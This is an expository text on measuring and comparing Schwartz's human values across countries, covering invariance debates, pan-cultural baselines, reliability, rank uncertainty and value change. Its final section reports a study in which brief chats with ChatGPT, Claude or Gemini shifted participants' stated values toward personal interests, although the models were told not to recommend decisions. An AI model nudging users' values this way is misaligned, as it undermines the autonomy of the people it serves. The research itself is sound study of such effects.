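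### Does failing the test matter?

Some researchers think the tests themselves are at fault. In *Non-Invariance?* (2021), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, including Ronald Inglehart, argue that non-invariance is overstated as a problem and that its causes are misunderstood. Their main example is Welzel's index of emancipative values, which uses World Values Survey questions to measure support for personal freedom and equal opportunities.

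Their first argument is that arithmetic alone can make the correlations between items differ from country to country. If half the people in a country approve of divorce and half approve of abortion, the correlation between the two answers can be as high as 1. If half the people in another country approve of divorce but only 5% approve of abortion, the correlation cannot exceed .23, even if everyone who approves of abortion also approves of divorce. The items would look less closely related in the second country even though people in both countries understood them in the same way.

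The second argument is that a measure can fail the test and still be useful. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a statement on a critic's website, Welzel objects to treating internal coherence as the main standard of quality. He thinks this standard leads researchers to reject measures that have strong, meaningful relationships with the things they should relate to.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of measure such an index is. In a reflective measure, like the model at the start of this section, the value produces the answers, so the items should correlate. A formative measure is defined as the sum of its parts, such as an index of social position that combines income and schooling. The parts need not correlate, and a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. If the index of emancipative values is formative, it should not be judged by whether its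 items correlate.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply to each point in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They say that Welzel and colleagues have not given enough theoretical reason to treat values as formative, and ignore how difficult formative measures are to validate. They add that other forms of factor analysis can handle answers that pile up at the end of a scale, and that checking a measure against related variables in different countries already assumes that its scores are comparable. The co-authors include Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Bengt Muthén, so some of the people defending the tests developed them or applied them to Schwartz's scales.

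The objection about related variables is strong. Suppose people in every country care equally about personal freedom, but the intercept of one item rises with national wealth, perhaps because the item mentions a situation more familiar in rich countries. Scores will then correlate with wealth, as Welzel's theory would predict, but the correlation will be entirely due to bias.

Fischer, Poortinga and colleagues, in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, make this case with two simulations, earlier research on intelligence and response styles, and World Values Survey data. But they agree with Welzel and colleagues that the standard test can mislead when the data violate its assumptions. Welzel and colleagues maintained their position in *Against the Mainstream*, which offers a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed-ended scales produce non-invariance.

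The arithmetic is correct, so a failed test does not prove that people understood the items differently. But the argument applies most clearly to loadings, in countries where nearly everyone answers at one end of the scale. Schwartz's questionnaires mostly have similar loadings across countries, and it is the intercepts that differ. The argument still has some force here, because benevolence items are rated near the top of the scale, which can distort intercepts too. A measure may also predict national differences well overall and still misplace particular countries. That is tolerable when studying the general relationship between values and wealth, but not when comparing how much Danes and Belgians care about tradition.

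### Why an order of values requires more than invariance

Schwartz and Cieciuch accept that researchers cannot compare averages without scalar invariance, but state that metric invariance is enough for comparing hierarchies of values across cultures. This does not follow, because a hierarchy is an order of averages. In the German figures given earlier, self-direction leads security by 0.20. If one of the two security items had an intercept 0.4 higher in Germany than elsewhere, that bias alone would raise security's score by 0.2. Correcting it would double self-direction's lead, and correcting an equal bias in the other direction would remove the lead. Either bias could occur even if the loadings were equal in every country, which is all that metric invariance requires.

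Even full scalar invariance would not be enough to establish an order of values. It means that security items work the same way in Germany as in Italy, but ranking security against self-direction also requires the items for those two values to be comparable with each other, which none of these tests checks.

The model shows why. Under scalar invariance, the average answer to an item in country j is

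τ + λμⱼ,

where μⱼ is the average importance of the value in that country. Now add any number d to μⱼ in every country, and subtract λd from the intercept of each item for that value. The average answer becomes

(τ − λd) + λ(μⱼ + d) = τ + λμⱼ,

the same as before. The model fits exactly as well, and the differences between countries have not changed. But researchers could choose a different d for each value. By adding 3 to power and nothing to benevolence, they could put power first everywhere without any effect on the fit. The data cannot show which choice is right.

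In practice, researchers avoid the choice by fixing every value's average at zero in one country, so the results have the same limit as the factor scores described earlier. When Davidov and colleagues compared Denmark with Spain, the model could show that Spaniards care more than Danes about security, but not that Spaniards care more about security than about hedonism.

Ranking values by raw scores therefore also assumes that "like me" reflects the same degree of importance whichever value the portrait describes. Suppose people everywhere are embarrassed to say they resemble someone who wants to be rich, and answer one point lower than they would if they were candid. Power will then score too low in every country, but the items will still pass every test of invariance because the error is the same everywhere.

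The assumption is safer for large gaps than for small ones. Across the 49 groups, the median centred score was 0.79 for caring for one's own group and −1.40 for dominance over people. Embarrassment or wording would have to shift the answers by more than two points on a six-point scale to reverse that order. A shift of a few tenths could easily change the order of the values in the middle.

In the Schwartz Value Survey and best-worst questions, respondents judge importance more directly, so they put the values on a common scale themselves. But they are judging particular words, and the order can depend on which words the researcher chose.

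## Comparing the orders of different countries

On average, people in most countries put their values in much the same order. The main evidence comes from Schwartz and Bardi, who used SVS ratings from 63 countries to calculate a pan-cultural baseline, the average importance of each value across national samples. Most countries' orders follow this baseline closely. Some of these countries still differ from it considerably on particular values, and people within any one country differ from each other much more.

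### The pan-cultural baseline

Schwartz and Bardi calculated the baseline separately for the teachers (about 14,000 people), the students (about 19,000) and the 13 more general samples described earlier. They first centred each sample's ratings on 4.00, then gave every country equal weight, so Cyprus influenced the baseline as much as China did.

The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets. These show how much the national averages vary, not how much individuals do.

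| Value | General samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 (.27) | 4.68 (.28) | 4.59 (.25) |
| Self-direction | 4.42 (.27) | 4.45 (.31) | 4.58 (.31) |
| Universalism | 4.42 (.18) | 4.41 (.31) | 4.25 (.29) |
| Security | 4.38 (.42) | 4.25 (.39) | 3.99 (.36) |
| Conformity | 4.19 (.47) | 4.17 (.47) | 3.98 (.48) |
| Achievement | 3.85 (.39) | 3.85 (.34) | 4.02 (.30) |
| Hedonism | 3.73 (.52) | 3.41 (.59) | 3.82 (.65) |
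| Stimulation | 3.08 (.39) | 2.92 (.41) | 3.43 (.34) |
| Tradition | 2.85 (.55) | 3.02 (.45) | 2.73 (.48) |
| Power | 2.35 (.41) | 2.38 (.55) | 2.39 (.43) |

Benevolence comes first and power last in every column. Students put achievement above security and conformity, but otherwise the three orders hardly differ. Weighting eight world regions equally, instead of countries, left the order unchanged among both teachers and students.

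Some differences between adjacent ranks mean little, however. Benevolence leads self-direction by only .01 among students, and in the general samples self-direction, universalism and security did not differ significantly. The baseline is much better evidence that people value benevolence over power than that they value universalism over security.

To see whether individual countries shared this order, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each country's ten averages with the baseline, recalculated without that country. The mean correlation was .92 for the general samples, .90 for teachers and .91 for students. Across all the samples, 83% correlated at .80 or more.

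Who answered the questionnaire could matter as much as where they lived. Chile's national sample had the lowest correlation with its baseline of the 13 general samples, at .80, but Chilean students correlated at .96 with the student baseline. French teachers correlated at .74 with the teacher baseline, while French students and the French national sample correlated at .89 and .90 with theirs. One sample is therefore not enough to call Chile or France typical or unusual.

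Part of the agreement between countries may also come from the questionnaire. If people in many countries are embarrassed about wanting wealth or power, the national orders would look more alike. The evidence from Finland and Israel about people who present themselves in a flattering light concerns differences between individuals, so it cannot rule this out. Schwartz and Bardi checked that the order did not depend heavily on which items they chose for each value.

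### Where conformity comes first

The African samples were the main exception. Students in six African countries had a mean correlation of .73 with the baseline, and teachers in five had a mean of .80. In every other region the mean was at least .86 for students and .89 for teachers. Ugandan students had the lowest correlation, at .57, followed by students in Fiji (.62), Nigeria (.64), Ghana (.66) and the Philippines (.69). The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two sets of scores have in common, so the Ugandan students' scores shared only about a third of their variance with the baseline.

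All the Black African samples put conformity first and rated self-direction unusually low, as did the students in Fiji and the Philippines. The SVS had worked badly in several of these places, so random error probably explains part of the mismatch. But random error would not make the African samples agree. When Schwartz and Bardi compared each African country with the average of the others, the mean correlation was .92 for teachers and .94 for students. These samples seem to share a different order, although a shared difficulty with the questionnaire could also have made them more alike.

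Schwartz and Bardi made the same comparison elsewhere to test whether neighbouring countries had copied values from each other. Outside Africa, countries correlated on average only .01 more closely with their own region than with the world, and Schwartz and Bardi concluded that there was little support for copying. But when correlations are this high, the difference can be larger than it looks. Western European students correlated at .97 with their region and .93 with the world, which leaves 6% of the variance unshared with their region and 14% unshared with the world.

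### Why benevolence might come first and power last

Schwartz and Bardi explain the baseline by what societies need to function. The first and most important requirement is that members of close groups cooperate and support each other. Next, people must be willing to work, solve problems and come up with new ideas. Finally, they must be able to satisfy some of their own desires, or they will stop contributing to the group.

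On this account, benevolence ranks first because it motivates people to help those around them even when nobody is watching, and families start teaching it early. Universalism helps people get on with outsiders at school or at work, but it can threaten solidarity within a group that is in conflict with another. Self-direction ranks high because it encourages new ideas and satisfies the individual, usually without harming others.

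Security and conformity rank in the middle because they prevent conflict but also hold back people's desires and willingness to try something new. Achievement also ranks in the middle because it makes people work hard but can set them against each other. Hedonism and stimulation mainly serve the individual. Tradition ranks low because it concerns beliefs and symbols that have little effect on everyday dealings with others. Power comes last because pursuing it often means dominating or exploiting people.

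Schwartz and Bardi call this explanation tentative and say that there are "no definitive empirical answers" to why the baseline has this order. They already knew the order when they proposed the explanation, and they did not measure how much any value contributes to a society. In their account, most values have both benefits and drawbacks, and they give no rule for weighing them. If conformity had ranked first everywhere, the need for cooperation could have explained that too.

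Schwartz and Bardi explain the value priorities of the African samples by suggesting that these respondents grew up in large households, with more than ten people on average, several generations and little privacy. Such households need rules and obedience to run smoothly, and children in them have little opportunity to develop independence. These African countries had larger households and higher birth rates than any others in the study, which fits the explanation, but they differ from the rest in many other ways. A better test would compare people from large and small households in the same country, but Schwartz and Bardi report no such comparison.

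Another proposed explanation comes from research on motivation. According to Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory, people everywhere need close relationships and autonomy, which would account for the high ratings of benevolence and self-direction. Money, fame and power are, in this theory, goals that bring less direct satisfaction. The theory explains the top and bottom of the order better than the middle.

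The usual order seems to develop early. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that it had already formed among 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand. This fits both explanations, since seven-year-olds have human needs but have also been taught for years to be helpful. None of the six countries is in Africa or Asia, so the study does not show when the African order develops.

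### Singapore's teachers

Schwartz and Bardi argue that a country's order is easy to misread without the baseline. One of their examples is a sample of 149 teachers at four schools in Singapore. The last column of the table shows the difference between the Singapore score and the teacher baseline, divided by the standard deviation across countries.

| Value | Singapore rank | Baseline rank | Singapore score | Baseline score | Difference in standard deviations |
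|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1 | 4 | 4.71 | 4.25 | +1.2 |
| Benevolence | 2 | 1 | 4.67 | 4.68 | 0.0 |
| Conformity | 3 | 5 | 4.56 | 4.17 | +0.8 |
| Universalism | 4 | 3 | 4.25 | 4.41 | −0.5 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 2 | 3.97 | 4.45 | −1.5 |
| Achievement | 6 | 6 | 3.60 | 3.85 | −0.7 |
| Tradition | 7 | 8 | 3.58 | 3.02 | +1.2 |
| Hedonism | 8 | 7 | 2.91 | 3.41 | −0.8 |
| Stimulation | 9 | 9 | 2.78 | 2.92 | −0.3 |
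| Power | 10 | 10 | 2.47 | 2.38 | +0.2 |

Two statistics measure how well such orders agree. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference D between a value's two ranks. For n values it is

1 − 6ΣD² / [n(n² − 1)].

The squared differences for Singapore add up to 26, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 156/990, or .84. Kendall's rank correlation is based on pairs of values. Ten values form 45 pairs, of which 38 are in the same order in both rankings and 7 are in the opposite order, so Kendall's correlation is (38 − 7)/45, or .69. Both statistics are 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, but they are on different scales, so the lower Kendall figure does not mean that the orders agree less.

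A Spearman correlation of .84 between the Singapore order and the baseline is very unlikely to arise by chance, since a random order of ten values would reach .65 only about one time in forty. But this shows only that the two orders are related, which hardly anyone would doubt.

Compared with teachers elsewhere, the average teacher in the Singapore sample was unusually conservative in Schwartz's sense, with high scores for security, conformity and tradition. The Singapore order alone suggests people who care about safety and about helping those close to them, with some regard for independence but not much for tradition. Self-direction is in the middle of that order, but its score is 1.5 standard deviations below the average for teachers elsewhere. If national averages follow a normal distribution, only about one country in 16 would score lower. Tradition is seventh in Singapore, but its score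 is well above the average for teachers elsewhere.

Ranks do not show the size of these differences. Tradition is .56 points above the baseline, the largest difference in the table, but moves up only one place. Benevolence moves down a place although its score is only .01 lower.

Comparing scores with a baseline also requires the questionnaire to work the same way everywhere, and it may not. One badly translated item is unlikely to explain the low score for self-direction, since the SVS measures it with five items. That item's average would have to be 2.4 points too low to produce the whole difference of .48. A smaller bias across all five items could produce it more easily, for instance if Singaporeans were reluctant to describe themselves as independent.

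### American students

The American example combines seven student samples from five universities, collected between 1989 and 1995. Here the comparison is with the student baseline.

| Value | US rank | Baseline rank | US score | Baseline score | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 1 | 4.70 | 4.59 | +0.4 |
| Achievement | 2 | 4 | 4.54 | 4.02 | +1.7 |
| Hedonism | 3 | 7 | 4.52 | 3.82 | +1.1 |
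| Self-direction | 4 | 2 | 4.37 | 4.58 | −0.7 |
| Conformity | 5 | 6 | 4.18 | 3.98 | +0.4 |
| Security | 6 | 5 | 3.86 | 3.99 | −0.4 |
| Universalism | 7 | 3 | 3.77 | 4.25 | −1.7 |
| Stimulation | 8 | 8 | 3.53 | 3.43 | +0.3 |
| Tradition | 9 | 9 | 2.87 | 2.73 | +0.3 |
| Power | 10 | 10 | 2.67 | 2.39 | +0.7 |

For the American students, the rank correlations with the baseline are .75 (Spearman) and .60 (Kendall), both lower than for the Singaporean teachers. But the ordinary correlation, which uses the scores instead of the ranks, is .89 for both groups, although they depart from their baselines in very different ways. Hedonism, for example, is about one standard deviation above the baseline in the American sample and almost as far below it in Singapore.

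The American students stand out for rating achievement higher and universalism lower than students elsewhere. Their top value, benevolence, does little to distinguish them, because it is also first in the baseline and their score is only slightly above average. Power is last in their order, but students elsewhere rated it even lower, so its position does not show a rejection of power.

Schwartz and Bardi compare this to a personality test on which a man scores 99 for neuroticism and 105 for conscientiousness. The average score for neuroticism is lower than for conscientiousness, and compared with other people he is high in neuroticism and low in conscientiousness, even though his own two scores make him look more conscientious than neurotic.

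They add that the American profile fits the view of writers who describe Americans as enterprising and self-indulgent, with little commitment to the common good. This is weak support, because so many people have written about the American character that almost any profile would fit what some have said. The students also don't represent the whole country. The American teachers' order correlated at .95 with the teacher baseline, so it was more typical than the students' order.

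### How similar orders can hide large differences

A country's ratings can correlate highly with the baseline and still differ from it by a lot, because the baseline scores are so far apart. Among teachers, benevolence averages 2.3 points more than power. Teachers in one country can rate power half a point higher than usual and benevolence half a point lower, and benevolence will still be far ahead.

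Suppose a country's score for each value is the baseline score plus a deviation. Let B be the standard deviation of the ten baseline scores and S the standard deviation of the country's ten deviations. If the deviations are unrelated to the baseline scores, the correlation between the country and the baseline is

r = B / √(B² + S²).

B is about .74 for teachers. If a country differed from the baseline by one standard deviation on every value, with the differences up and down cancelling out, S would be about .42 by the figures in the first table, and r would be .87. The country would look typical by its correlation even though it was unusual on all ten values.

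How distinctive a country seems also depends on which countries it is compared with. A typical African sample is unusual by the world baseline because it ranks conformity first, but would look ordinary beside other African samples. The baseline is an average of the countries researchers happened to study, not a standard that countries ought to meet.

### How much people differ within a country

National averages show how countries differ but not how much their citizens have in common. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined both using three data sets: SVS ratings from 41,968 teachers and students in 67 countries, portrait questionnaires from 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries.

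Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Values related to autonomy, close relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. They conclude that the results refute strong claims that culture determines people's values. Only conformity seemed a good candidate for a value whose importance people within a culture agree on.

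Fischer and Schwartz also considered whether people might judge themselves against those around them. A devout person in a very devout country may feel no more traditional than average and answer that way, which would make countries look more similar than they are. The researchers report that neither this effect nor response styles explained their results.

Fischer and Schwartz found that country accounted on average for only 2% to 12% of the variance in individuals' values, according to *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018). The rest was variation among people in the same country and random error in their answers. *Burnout among psychotherapists* found a similar pattern in 12 European countries during the coronavirus pandemic, though it covered only psychotherapists.

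Different countries have very similar average rankings of values, even though their citizens disagree widely, because averaging cancels out many of the differences between individuals. In almost any country, some people care a great deal about tradition and others hardly at all, but the national average for tradition can still be close to the average elsewhere.

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, express such results as the overlap between two groups' answers. Let d be the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If both groups' answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, the overlap is

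2Φ(−|d|/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Psychologists conventionally call a d of .8 large, but the two groups would still overlap by 69%. With a d of .5 the overlap is 80%, and with .2 it is 92%.

Hanel and colleagues compared every pair of 60 countries in the World Values Survey, using answers from 86,272 people on 22 variables, including Schwartz's ten values, moral attitudes and trust. The average overlap was 84% between two countries, about 90% between religious denominations, 96% between groups that differed in age, income or education, and 97% between men and women. Answers therefore differed more between countries than between any of these other groups, though they still mostly overlapped.

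The two sets of results are consistent. If country accounts for 12% of the variance, two randomly chosen countries will differ on average by about d = .4, which corresponds to an overlap of about 84%.

Some differences between countries are much larger than the average, mostly in moral attitudes rather than abstract values. On the acceptability of things such as abortion and homosexuality, the smallest overlap between two countries was 6%. Pakistanis were the least accepting, and the Dutch and Swedes the most. Age could also matter more than the average suggests. People born in 1946 or earlier and people born after 1990 overlapped by 65% in how much they valued stimulation, well below the typical overlap between two countries.

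A small difference between countries can matter in practice even when their scores overlap heavily, because a small difference in averages has a larger effect at the extremes. Suppose two countries differ by a d of .4 on tradition, and 2.3% of people in the less traditional one care about it enough to join a campaign. About 5.5% of people in the other country would then care that much, more than twice as many.

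Random error also makes countries look more alike. The World Values Survey measured each of Schwartz's values with a single item, and any error in people's answers counts as variation within the country. If error made up half the variance within countries, an observed d of .39 would correspond to a true d of about .55, and the overlap would fall from about 85% to 78%.

The way researchers present national differences affects how large they seem. In one experiment, Hanel and colleagues showed 291 people graphs of two groups whose averages differed by half a standard deviation (d = .5), which corresponds to an overlap of 80%. People who saw overlapping curves estimated the similarity at 78% on average, while those who saw a conventional bar chart of the averages estimated it at 65%. A chart of national value scores can therefore make countries seem further apart than they are, even if every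 number in it is correct.

### What "the values of a country" can mean

The teachers sampled in Singapore rated self-direction lower on average than teachers in most other countries did, but they still gave it an average of 3.97 on a scale where 3 means important. This result falls well short of showing that Singaporeans in general do not value independence.

We can infer little about any particular teacher even from that narrower statement. Suppose individual teachers' scores for self-direction have a standard deviation of one point, both in Singapore and elsewhere. With a difference of .48 between the averages, the two distributions would overlap by about 81%. Although Singapore's average is unusually low among countries, a randomly chosen teacher from a country at the baseline would care more about self-direction than a randomly chosen Singaporean teacher only about 63% of the time, compared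 with 50% if nationality made no difference.

A country's average order of values may be uncommon among its people. Suppose half the people in a country rate tradition at 6, benevolence at 5 and self-direction at 2, while the other half rate tradition at 2, benevolence at 5 and self-direction at 6. Benevolence has the highest average, 5, and the other two values average 4. The national order puts benevolence first, although nobody in the country does, and it doesn't show that people are divided over tradition and self-direction.

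In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) raise a related objection to describing a culture by its average individual, arguing that averages do not adequately capture which values are compatible or in conflict for the people in that culture. Using two rounds of the European Social Survey, they instead describe cultures by how often people hold particular priorities. In the example above, their approach would show two groups of equal size. These results take more space to report than a single ranking, but they avoid attributing one order to a whole population.

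People in different countries can also rank values similarly while having different ideas of equality. Hanel, Maio and colleagues cite research in which Turks valued equality as much as people in other European countries but supported gender equality less. In most of the other countries, people who cared more about equality tended to support gender equality more, whereas in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative.

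## How stable and precise a measured order is

The Singaporean teachers in the last section put security above benevolence by only .04 points. To find out whether that order is real, a researcher could ask the same 149 teachers again next month, give them different items about the same values, or ask 149 other teachers. Each would test for a different kind of error. A larger sample, for example, reduces error from chance differences between teachers, but not error from how the items are worded.

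### How closely the items agree

Researchers most often report internal consistency, meaning how far people who score high on one item for a value also score high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If a value has k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r, alpha is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Two items that correlate at .35 therefore give .70/1.35, or .52. Roughly half the variance in people's scores comes from what the two items share, and the rest is random error or is specific to one item. Three such items would give .62 and five .73, so longer questionnaires have an advantage even if their items are no better.

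The table shows averages that Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) give for the ten values.

| Questionnaire | Samples or countries | Average alpha |
|---|---|---|
| European Social Survey, 21 items | 34 | .57 |
| SVS | 94 | .61 |
| PVQ, 40 items | 57 | .64 |
| PVQ, 57 items | 49 | .76 |

The average falls to .70 when researchers use the 57 items to measure the 19 narrower values, with three items each, and rises to .84 for the four wider groups. Humility has the lowest average of the 19, at .47, and Wang and colleagues also found it below .50 in most age groups in China.

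In the European survey, GESIS reports an alpha of .33 for tradition in Germany, compared with .70 for hedonism. For a two-item scale, an alpha of .33 implies that the answers correlated at only about .20. One tradition item describes a modest person and the other a person who follows customs, which Schwartz later separated into two values. GESIS explains that the items were meant to cover the breadth of each value rather than repeat one narrow part of it. A low alpha therefore doesn't prove that people answer carelessly, since someone who is modest but indifferent to custom can give the same two answers every time.

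This defence has a limit, though. *From Human Needs to Value-Driven Preferences*, a study of consumers' interest in a new food supply chain, reports alphas of .07 for conformity and .01 for tradition. The two tradition items were almost uncorrelated, so it is hard to say what their average measures.

Asking the same people twice tests more directly whether they would give similar answers again. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* cites average test-retest correlations of .65 for values in the SVS and .64 for Schwartz's ten values. Such correlations depend on the interval between tests, because people may remember their answers after a few days, and their values may have changed after a few years.

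### One person's order and a group's order

An order depends on differences between scores, and differences are less reliable than the scores themselves. If two scores have the same variance and the same reliability, and correlate at r, the reliability of the difference is

(reliability − r) / (1 − r).

If two value scores each have a reliability of .60 and correlate at .30, the reliability of the difference between them is (.60 − .30)/(1 − .30), or .43. Subtracting one score from the other removes what they have in common but leaves the random error in both. If the two values correlate at .50, as neighbours on Schwartz's circle might, the reliability falls to .20. The order of a person's values is therefore least certain among values with similar motives.

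Suppose scores on two values each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, people on average care equally about both values, and the reliability is .43. If someone scores half a point higher on one value, the probability that they really care more about it is about 64%. For a gap of a full point, it is 77%. A ranking of ten values contains 45 such comparisons, so some of them are likely to be wrong in almost anyone's profile.

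Group averages can still be precise, because random errors in different people's answers mostly cancel out. The standard error of an average, which measures how much the average would vary from sample to sample, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With 1,500 respondents and a standard deviation of 1, it is about .03. With a reliability of .52, the standard error is about 1.4 times what it would be with perfect measurement, and interviewing about twice as many people would offset the difference.

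Interviewing more people does not, however, correct correlations weakened by measurement error. If a value's true correlation with a perfectly measured behaviour is .40, a score with a reliability of .52 will show a correlation of about .29, no matter how large the sample is.

### Would other items give the same order?

Schwartz and Bardi tested how much the order of the ten values depended on the items used to measure them. They randomly split the SVS items for each value into two halves 20 times, and each time compared the orders the two halves produced, using average ratings from 49 samples in 43 countries. The rank correlation averaged .84 and ranged from .75 to .91. The ordinary correlation averaged .82, after correcting for the halves being shorter than the full questionnaire.

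In three quarters of the splits, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, tradition, stimulation and power stayed within one place of their average rank, and universalism, self-direction, security and achievement stayed within two. Schwartz and Bardi conclude that the order is probably independent of the particular items. They add that translations of the SVS produced similar orders despite using slightly different terms. But the translations vary the wording much more than the content, since a translated item about wealth is still about wealth.

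Their conclusion holds for the broad order, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, but not for fine differences. The Singaporean teachers' order also has a rank correlation of .84 with the baseline, and 7 of the 45 pairs of values are reversed between the two. So two sets of items about the same ten values can produce orders that differ about as much as the Singaporean teachers' order differs from the baseline. Larger samples would hardly help, because these ratings were already averages over many people.

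An item that is easy to endorse affects Singapore's differences from the baseline less than it affects the order, because teachers elsewhere rated the same item and it raises their score too. This is another reason to trust a country's distance from the baseline more than the order.

The wording of an item affects how strongly people endorse it. The European Social Survey's new item about rules describes someone who thinks it important never to violate rules or regulations. A respondent who takes rules seriously but sometimes crosses the road on a red light may choose "somewhat like me". If the item described someone who thinks it important to follow rules in most situations, the same respondent might choose "very much like me", and the average would rise even though nobody cared more about rules.

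The effect of wording on the ranking could be large because many values have similar scores. In the 49 cultural groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch studied, conformity to rules came 16th of the 19 values, with a median centred score of −0.26. If milder wording raised its score by half a point relative to the others, it would come ninth, just above hedonism. Averaging several items reduces the influence of any one sentence, but the new European scale measures 18 of the 19 values with only one item each.

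### Is the sample large enough to separate two ranks?

For the 149 teachers in Singapore, assume that ratings of each value have a standard deviation of 1 and that ratings of different values are uncorrelated. The standard error of the difference between two averages is then

√(1/149 + 1/149) ≈ 0.12.

A 95% confidence interval for security's lead of .04 over benevolence runs from about −.19 to .27, so the data are compatible with a clear lead for either value. The researchers would have needed about 4,800 teachers to distinguish a gap of .04 from zero.

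Even a standard error of .12 may be too low, since the teachers came from only four schools and colleagues may resemble each other. If just 2% of the variance lay between schools, the standard error would be about .15. A positive correlation between the two ratings would lower the standard error. If the correlation were .30, it would be about .10, ignoring the schools.

Testing one pair is not enough for a whole ranking, because with 45 pairs some differences will look significant by chance. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues developed a method that gives each item in a ranking a confidence set, meaning the range of ranks it could plausibly have. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for the method, explains it with countries, but it works the same way for values:

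1. Calculate the difference between one value's average and each of the others, with a confidence interval for each difference. The intervals must be wide enough that all of them are correct at once in, say, 95% of samples.
2. Count the values that are clearly higher and the values that are clearly lower, meaning those whose intervals exclude zero.
3. If a of the ten values are clearly higher and b are clearly lower, the rank is between a + 1 and 10 − b.

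Researchers set the width of the intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from their own respondents. The table uses a simpler and more cautious rule that needs only the published averages. It divides the permitted 5% error rate by the 45 pairs of values, so that the 5% limit applies to all ten ranges together. With the assumptions above, and again ignoring the schools, two values must differ by about .38 to count as clearly different.

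| Value | Rank in the Singapore sample | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 1 | 1–3 |
| Benevolence | 2 | 1–3 |
| Conformity | 3 | 1–4 |
| Universalism | 4 | 3–5 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 4–6 |
| Achievement | 6 | 5–7 |
| Tradition | 7 | 6–7 |
| Hedonism | 8 | 8–9 |
| Stimulation | 9 | 8–10 |
| Power | 10 | 9–10 |

The broad order of the ten values is clear, but the exact rank of each is uncertain. Any of the top three could be first. Bootstrapping the individual answers would probably narrow the range of possible ranks for some values.

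The bootstrap version guarantees its error rate only for large samples. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) offers a version whose guarantee holds for samples of any size when each respondent picks one option from a list. It uses political parties as its example, but the method could also be applied to the share of people who put each of Inglehart's goals first.

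All these ranges cover sampling error alone, not the effect of choosing different items.

### Change over the years

If people's values changed quickly, even a precise order would soon be out of date. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. Participants answered the survey seven times, and it covered all of Schwartz's ten values except tradition.

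Leijen and colleagues correlated each person's order of the nine values in 2008 with that person's order in 2020. The rank correlation averaged .61, with a median of .70, but for a quarter of people it was below .47, and a few had almost reversed their order. Part of the average comes from priorities that most Dutch people share. If nearly everyone puts benevolence above power, even the orders of two strangers will correlate.

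Leijen and colleagues therefore also checked, for each value separately, whether people who cared about it more than others did in 2008 still did so in 2020. The correlations between the two years averaged .44, ranging from .38 for power to .48 for self-direction.

Much of the apparent change between 2008 and 2020 is probably measurement error. The average correlation was .53 between 2008 and 2009, and it was also .53 across the three-year gaps later in the study. If real change were the main reason for these low figures, the correlation should have been lower over three years than over one. If hardly anyone's values changed in the first year, .53 reflects only the unreliability of the answers. Dividing the observed 2008–2020 correlation of .44 by .53 then gives about .83 as the correlation between people's real positions in those two years. If some people did change in the first year, the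 true figure is lower.

Average priorities changed mainly among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study. They came to care more about security and self-direction and less about power and stimulation. For Millennial women without higher education, the estimated score for stimulation fell by about .55 points over the 12 years, and the score for security rose by about .36. The oldest generation hardly changed. But Millennials valued hedonism more than older generations did, and this gap did not close as they aged. Both ageing and year of birth therefore seem to affect priorities.

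Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, also found that values keep changing in adulthood. They used two German samples. The first was 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers, who were 28 on average in 1999 and whom researchers followed until 2017. The second was 19,566 people from a representative panel, with data on values from 1990 onwards. All four wider groups of values changed up to about the age of 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age, and self-enhancement became less important.

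The evidence on conservation is weaker in the representative panel because its questions did not come from Schwartz's theory. Smallenbroek and colleagues measured conservation by how important people found having children and a happy partnership. These may matter more at 35 than at 21 even if someone's attachment to order and custom hasn't changed. The researchers checked how these questions relate to Schwartz's portraits in a separate sample of 1,027 people, but all of them were between 30 and 50.

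### Change within an hour

Stated priorities can also shift for a few minutes. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a short conversation with a language model has this effect. They recruited 200 American adults online, who each completed three rounds. In each round, participants read about someone facing a real dilemma, wrote advice for that person, and answered 19 items from the 57-item PVQ, one for each narrower value. The dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to others, such as choosing between a better job in another city and staying where one's partner is happier.

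The groups differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help participants think without recommending a decision, and the instructions named no values. A control group of 50 instead read a fixed AI-generated summary of the considerations.

The main outcome was personal focus, which is the average centred score for openness to change and self-enhancement minus the average for conservation and self-transcendence. The table shows how much more personal focus rose from the first round than it did in the control group. The effect size is the second-round difference divided by the first-round standard deviation of personal focus.

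| Model | Second round | Effect size | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.43 | 0.51 | Between −0.06 and +0.08 for all three models, none statistically significant |
| Claude | +0.38 | 0.46 | |
| Gemini | +0.31 | 0.37 | |

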